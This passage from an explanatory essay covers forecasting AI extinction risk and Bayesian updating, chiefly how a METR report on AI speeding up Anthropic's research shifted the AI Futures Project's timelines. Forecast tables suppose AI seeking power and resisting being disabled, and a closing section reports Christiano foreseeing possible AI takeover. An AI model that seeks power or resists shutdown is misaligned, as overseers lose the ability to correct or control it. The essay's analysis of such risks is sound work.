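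The shortlisted questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Many of the popular questions were about capability milestones. Questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00% of the maximum.

The ninefold figure probably exaggerates the method's advantage. The same eight superforecasters had helped choose the shortlisted questions, mostly for their high scores, whereas the researchers chose the rival questions for their popularity. The forecasting sites also don't try to find questions that bear on extinction. Still, the result suggests that the AI milestones people most enjoy predicting may provide very little evidence about the risk.

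The table lists some of the events that would change forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, and the average factor by which each would multiply the estimate. Four to six experts answered each question they were given, and they did not rate the one about mass deaths.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance, factor | Experts: chance, factor |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16%, 13 | 37%, 1.9 |
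| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6%, 23 | not asked |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38%, 2.4 | 54%, 1.4 |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 33%, 2.5 | 17%, 1.2 |

The experts' average estimate of extinction was 17%, so the first event would raise it to about 32%. No single person could coherently hold both of the superforecasters' average figures in the first row, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply an estimate by at most 1 / 0.16, or about 6, and their average multiplier is 13. The average is that high because one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. On average, the other seven would not have changed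 their estimates. One person's strong opinion also explains the high score for mass deaths. With so few people, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions, and they warn against relying on the ranking.

The superforecasters gave most weight to evidence of concrete harm, while the experts gave most weight to whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. A question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 had 0.14% of the maximum value for the superforecasters, but 4.2% for the four experts who answered it. The same capability result could therefore reasonably matter far more to one group than to the other.

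Seven of the superforecasters then estimated the risk of extinction for every combination of four events: the shutting out, the mass deaths, the power-seeking, and a panel of experts concluding that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible at low cost. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. This exercise avoids the error of multiplying overlapping updates, because the forecasters estimate the effect of each combination as a whole.

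Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was surprised that experts would be so much more worried after a warning shot. He wrote that such an event suggests AI is dangerous but could also reduce the risk by pushing leaders to act. The forecast should account for both effects. A conditional forecast describes what a person would believe after learning of an event, which can differ from what the event would cause. For example, new safety rules might make AI safer and still be a sign of greater risk, if governments would pass them only after something alarming.

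### When forecasters are surprised

The Institute's 2022 tournament shows what happened when many careful forecasters underestimated AI. The median superforecaster expected the first AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It came in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI benchmark achievements that occurred. The Institute's own assessment gives these figures for each result:

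| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, though they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the results are closely related. If superforecasters thought there was a 10% chance that AI in general would improve this fast, and it did, all four of their forecasts would do badly together. That would be closer to one mistake than four, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen one time in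 ten. A ratio between 2 and 4 in the experts' favour seems more reasonable.

Even that ratio is about who understands the pace of AI progress. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The benchmark results bear on this difference only to the extent that it comes from different views about speed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of whom were superforecasters from the tournament, already expected very capable AI by 2100. They mainly doubted that it would kill everyone by then.

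A forecaster who gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance should ask why their forecast was so low. If they had ignored how quickly language models were improving, they should raise their forecasts for other AI milestones too, probably by a lot. They should consider their estimate of extinction risk separately, because even a very surprising result can leave it unchanged.

### Small steps and strong evidence

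*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) separately measured how often forecasters updated and how far they moved each time, using over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The least accurate tended either to restate their first estimate or to change it rarely and by a lot.

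The people who made small updates were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better and needed less correction, so making smaller updates won't necessarily make someone else accurate. Someone whose first estimate left out years of AI progress may need one large correction before small updates make sense. The tournament's questions also resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn from their scores, unlike questions about extinction by 2100.

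People can also update by the wrong amount, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler propose that this happens because people usually know which direction to revise their estimates but are unsure how far, so they tend to make moderate updates in both cases.

Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence and treats every piece of evidence as if its strength were halfway between its true strength and one bit.

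| True strength | Correct new credence | Their new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 21% | 27% |
| 1 bit | 33% | 33% |
| 4 bits | 80% | 59% |

Telling this person to update less in general would fix the first error in the table but make the last one worse. They need to estimate the strength of each piece of evidence separately.

### Writing the update down first

The most practical way to do that is to estimate the strength of a result before it arrives, as Christiano did with his Olympiad bet. Afterwards, people tend to overestimate how predictable the result was, and they can choose whichever likelihood ratio suits the view they already hold.

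A useful record needs only three numbers: the current credence in the hypothesis, and the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to transformative AI by 2035. They are waiting to see whether, within a year, expert reviewers will accept research papers that AI agents wrote without help. They give this a 50% chance if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and a 25% chance if it won't. These figures are made up, but they determine everything else:

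P(accepted) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 32.5%

P(H given accepted) = 0.15 / 0.325 = 46%

P(H given not accepted) = 0.15 / 0.675 = 22%

Success should therefore raise the person's estimate by 16 points, and failure should lower it by 8. If 46% seems far too high after a success, or if they can't imagine failure changing their estimate at all, they can find the faulty number before the result arrives. By the Institute's measure, the answer to this question would remove an average of nearly 5% of their uncertainty, more than twice the figure for Alice's question. Someone with time to follow only a few results could use the same calculation to choose which ones.

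The forecaster should also record exactly what counts as success, which in this example includes who the reviewers are, how much help the agents may have and how many papers they may submit, since one acceptance in a thousand attempts would mean much less than one in three. Adding a sentence on what success would probably look like helps keep people from imagining different events. If the agents then succeed in an unexpected way, such as by copying an obscure paper, the forecaster has a good reason to depart from the planned update and can explain why.

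McCaslin and colleagues' survey used a simple check that catches some errors. It asked people to revise their answers if their probability for an event, multiplied by their estimate of the risk given that event, exceeded their estimate of the overall risk.

Nobody yet knows how closely people follow the updates on AI risk that they write down in advance. Most of the Institute's questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters move as they said they would. There is already one sign that they may not. Between July 2023 and the early 2024 survey on combinations of events, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in the intervening months or simply the effort of thinking through the scenarios.

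## How one report moved forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had updated its model of AI progress in August 2026, so it already had a probability on record when METR reported an acceleration in November. The model had made that acceleration very unlikely. Within five days of the report, the project sharply shortened its timelines, while other readers hardly changed theirs.

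### What METR found at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details of this kind had previously come from the AI companies themselves. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

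METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

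Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR said that gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 is probably too high.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't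 discuss, and warned that much of what it had to leave out "had multiple plausible interpretations".

### The AI Futures Project's update

The project had already shortened its timelines twice in 2026. It was forecasting the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's forecasters, thought this had an even chance of happening.

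| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that these horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months, and Lifland to four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

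In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three estimated how capable an AI has to be to count as an Automated Coder, which is only one quantity in the same model. They could therefore agree even if another part of the model was wrong, such as how much AI speeds up research before that point.

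The project had some reason to expect slower progress in 2026 than actually occurred. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July.

The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), started by working out how much of METR's doubling was due to AI. They put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7, which is about what one gets by applying the 80% to a multiplier:

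2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of any, the project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different settings for quantities nobody knows exactly. Lifland and colleagues then made an ordinary Bayesian update by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the acceleration of 1.7, without changing the model itself. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 futures had reached that level. They next looked at when the remaining futures produced a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI.

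They compared the answer with several simpler methods:

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's speedup of research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
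| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it allows AI to speed up its own improvement further. It also assumes that AI is already more capable. In the median future that passes the filter, AI had the research taste (skill at choosing which research to pursue) of a typical human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI's designs for new tests were of no use to METR's staff, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

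Lifland and colleagues also tried matching a second data point, an acceleration due to AI of 1.2 in May. Adding it made the predictions later, because in most simulated futures that matched November alone, the acceleration had grown even faster than from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November.

The final forecasts combine these results with the authors' judgement. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. All the authors now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They said METR's report was the largest single influence on these changes.

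Lifland's change was larger than Kokotajlo's. In August, he had given only a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, would arrive by June 2027. He would probably have given about a 15% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Moving from 15% to just above 50% takes a likelihood ratio of almost 6, or two and a half bits. By comparison, Christiano had planned to update by one bit if AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

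### Is the model wrong?

Filtering assumes that the model is right and only its settings were off. But a result the model made so unlikely is also evidence that the model itself is wrong. Suppose, as an illustration, that someone had given a 20% chance that the model was wrong in some basic way, and that an acceleration of at least 1.7 had a 30% chance if so and a 4% chance if the model was right. After learning of the acceleration, their credence that the model is wrong should be

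(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.06 / 0.092 = 65%

They should then give the filtered model only about a third of the weight in their forecast. If the filtered model implied a 90% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and their best guess without it was 40%, their new forecast should be about 57%. Someone who had initially given only a 5% chance that the model was wrong would now raise that to 28% and forecast about 76%.

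If the model failed because it left out some way in which AI speeds up research, a corrected version might give even earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues considered possible changes to the model's structure and settings, but reached no firm conclusion about where it had failed. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their own forecasts seem to have been more cautious than the filtered model's, which gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher within about three months.

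The result might also be wrong. METR didn't observe an acceleration of 1.7 directly, and a surprising figure is more likely than an expected one to be a mistake. In the same illustration, the overall chance of a true acceleration of at least 1.7 was 9.2% before the report. The table assumes METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it was true, and shows how the chance after the report depends on how often METR would report it if the true acceleration was lower.

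| Explanation of the report | If METR overestimates 10% of the time | If METR overestimates 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right and its settings were off | 13% | 26% |
| The model is wrong | 25% | 49% |
| The acceleration is below 1.7 | 62% | 25% |

Only the explanation in the first row fully justifies filtering, and it is not the most likely one in either column. Readers who trust METR should mostly doubt the model, while those who think such estimates are often too high should mostly doubt the figure.

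### A few data points and a guess

The figure of 1.7 depends on both of METR's estimates, the doubling and AI's share of it. Applying the same formula to other plausible values gives:

| Total acceleration | AI's share | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 |

The first row uses METR's result for all developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so this result would have surprised few people. METR's uncertainty is therefore wide enough to include both an expected result and one that was very unlikely under the model.

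The AECI trend since October 2025 rests on few models. In spring, Todd warned that the most impressive of them, Claude Mythos Preview, might owe its score to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. He says one could still argue for that possibility using only the public models.

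A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that progress 1.63 times as fast afterwards fit the data quite well. The reader still thought METR was right about a doubling, but that it had begun recently and the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5. The error bars are large enough that the apparent pattern could be noise. Other explanations are also possible. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major cause, and another favored a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic removed from the report.

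Forecasts from so few points are very sensitive to each one. Suppose AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, and the excess over 1 grows exponentially. That excess rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, so by May 2027 it would reach about 2.5, for a total speedup of about 3.5. Nobody measures the speedup directly, and an error of only 0.1 in the May estimate would change the forecast considerably. If the true figure was 1.1, the forecast for May 2027 would be 5.9, and if it was 1.3, the forecast would be 2.6.

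### How much faster the researchers would have to work

One way to check METR's conclusion is to ask what else would have to be true. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, calculated how much AI would have to be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and larger training runs are another. For AI to double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, speeding up the output by some factor takes that factor squared in labour:

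2² to 3² = 4 to 9

New ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out, so keeping up the faster pace takes an even larger speedup, which Cotra roughly estimates at tenfold. She noted that Anthropic's staff were reporting a speedup of about twelvefold. She called METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls that staff answered with emoji on Slack. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. He argues that even a sevenfold speedup has absurd consequences. On his assumptions, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should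 prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI.

OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies a speedup of only 1.3 times, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this comparison leaves out whatever it added over having no AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's true speedup is slightly higher than this survey suggests. The survey is still a useful check, because people will more readily call themselves twelve times as productive than say they would give up nearly all their colleagues to keep using AI.

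Tadepalli also thinks that METR gave too little weight to the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. He calculates that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without any other change. AI and everything else would then account for an acceleration of 2 / 1.24, or about 1.6, so this argument alone lowers the project's 1.7 only slightly. For AI to have contributed only half of the doubling, as Tadepalli expects, computing power for experiments would need to have grown even faster or had a larger effect.

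His other evidence concerns Google DeepMind. Its Gemini 4 models did very well on benchmarks that autumn, although he thinks DeepMind had weaker internal models than its rivals. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker AI should have struggled to catch up. This makes METR's explanation somewhat less likely, but DeepMind may have caught up for reasons unrelated to how much AI helps Anthropic.

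### Why some readers moved and others didn't

Mowshowitz accepted METR's main findings but made only minor updates, because he had made his major ones earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that other people were making updates they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration inside their companies, and six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. He asked what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

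This is a disagreement about how probable the report was beforehand. A reader who had given such findings a 70% chance could multiply their credence in any hypothesis by at most 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, while a reader who had given them a 4% chance could multiply it by up to 25. Mowshowitz's complaint is therefore consistent with his own small update. The complaint also fits the project's August forecast, in which Kokotajlo estimated that AI sped up programmers by a factor of 2, although he knew of a survey in which Anthropic's staff had estimated a factor of 4. He had reason to discount that survey, because developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them, but he may have discounted it too much.

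Anthropic's public statements were also less clear than Mowshowitz suggests. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A reader who took the public wording to mean 1.3 had much more to learn in November than one who took it to mean 1.9. An outside check on a company's claims is also new evidence even if it only confirms them, because the company might have been exaggerating.

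Mowshowitz's forecast ended up fairly close to the project's, though he changed his much less. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Tadepalli calls people's updates suspiciously asymmetric. Some difference in size is justified, because a surprising finding should change people's estimates more than an expected one. But people would be wrong to treat a fast year at Anthropic as evidence of rapid automation while ignoring slower results from OpenAI and DeepMind.

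His first objection doesn't depend on METR's figures. METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, and many people with long timelines doubt that automating AI research would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything. Such an AI might still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Suppose two people accept the report in full and raise their probability that AI will automate AI research before 2029 from 30% to 70%. Both think that superintelligence before 2029 would require this automation. The first sees a 90% chance that superintelligence would then arrive before 2029, so their overall estimate of superintelligence by that date rises from 27% to 63%. The second puts that chance at 25%, so their overall estimate rises only from 7.5% to 17.5%.

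The first person's view is closer to Kokotajlo's. The second person ends up near Erdil, who later that month still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at only about 20%. Patel, who expects skill at AI research to carry over to other fields, moved toward Kokotajlo's view.

Christiano also links rapid progress to danger. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, long known for arguing that progress would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress soon and sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until AI's alignment and security are much better. METR's report is relevant to Carlsmith's later premises, about AI seeking power and people failing to stop it, mainly because it suggests there may be less time to correct failures.

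In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This assessment is compatible with Christiano's alarm, because he is worried about the models that such fast progress could produce within a year.
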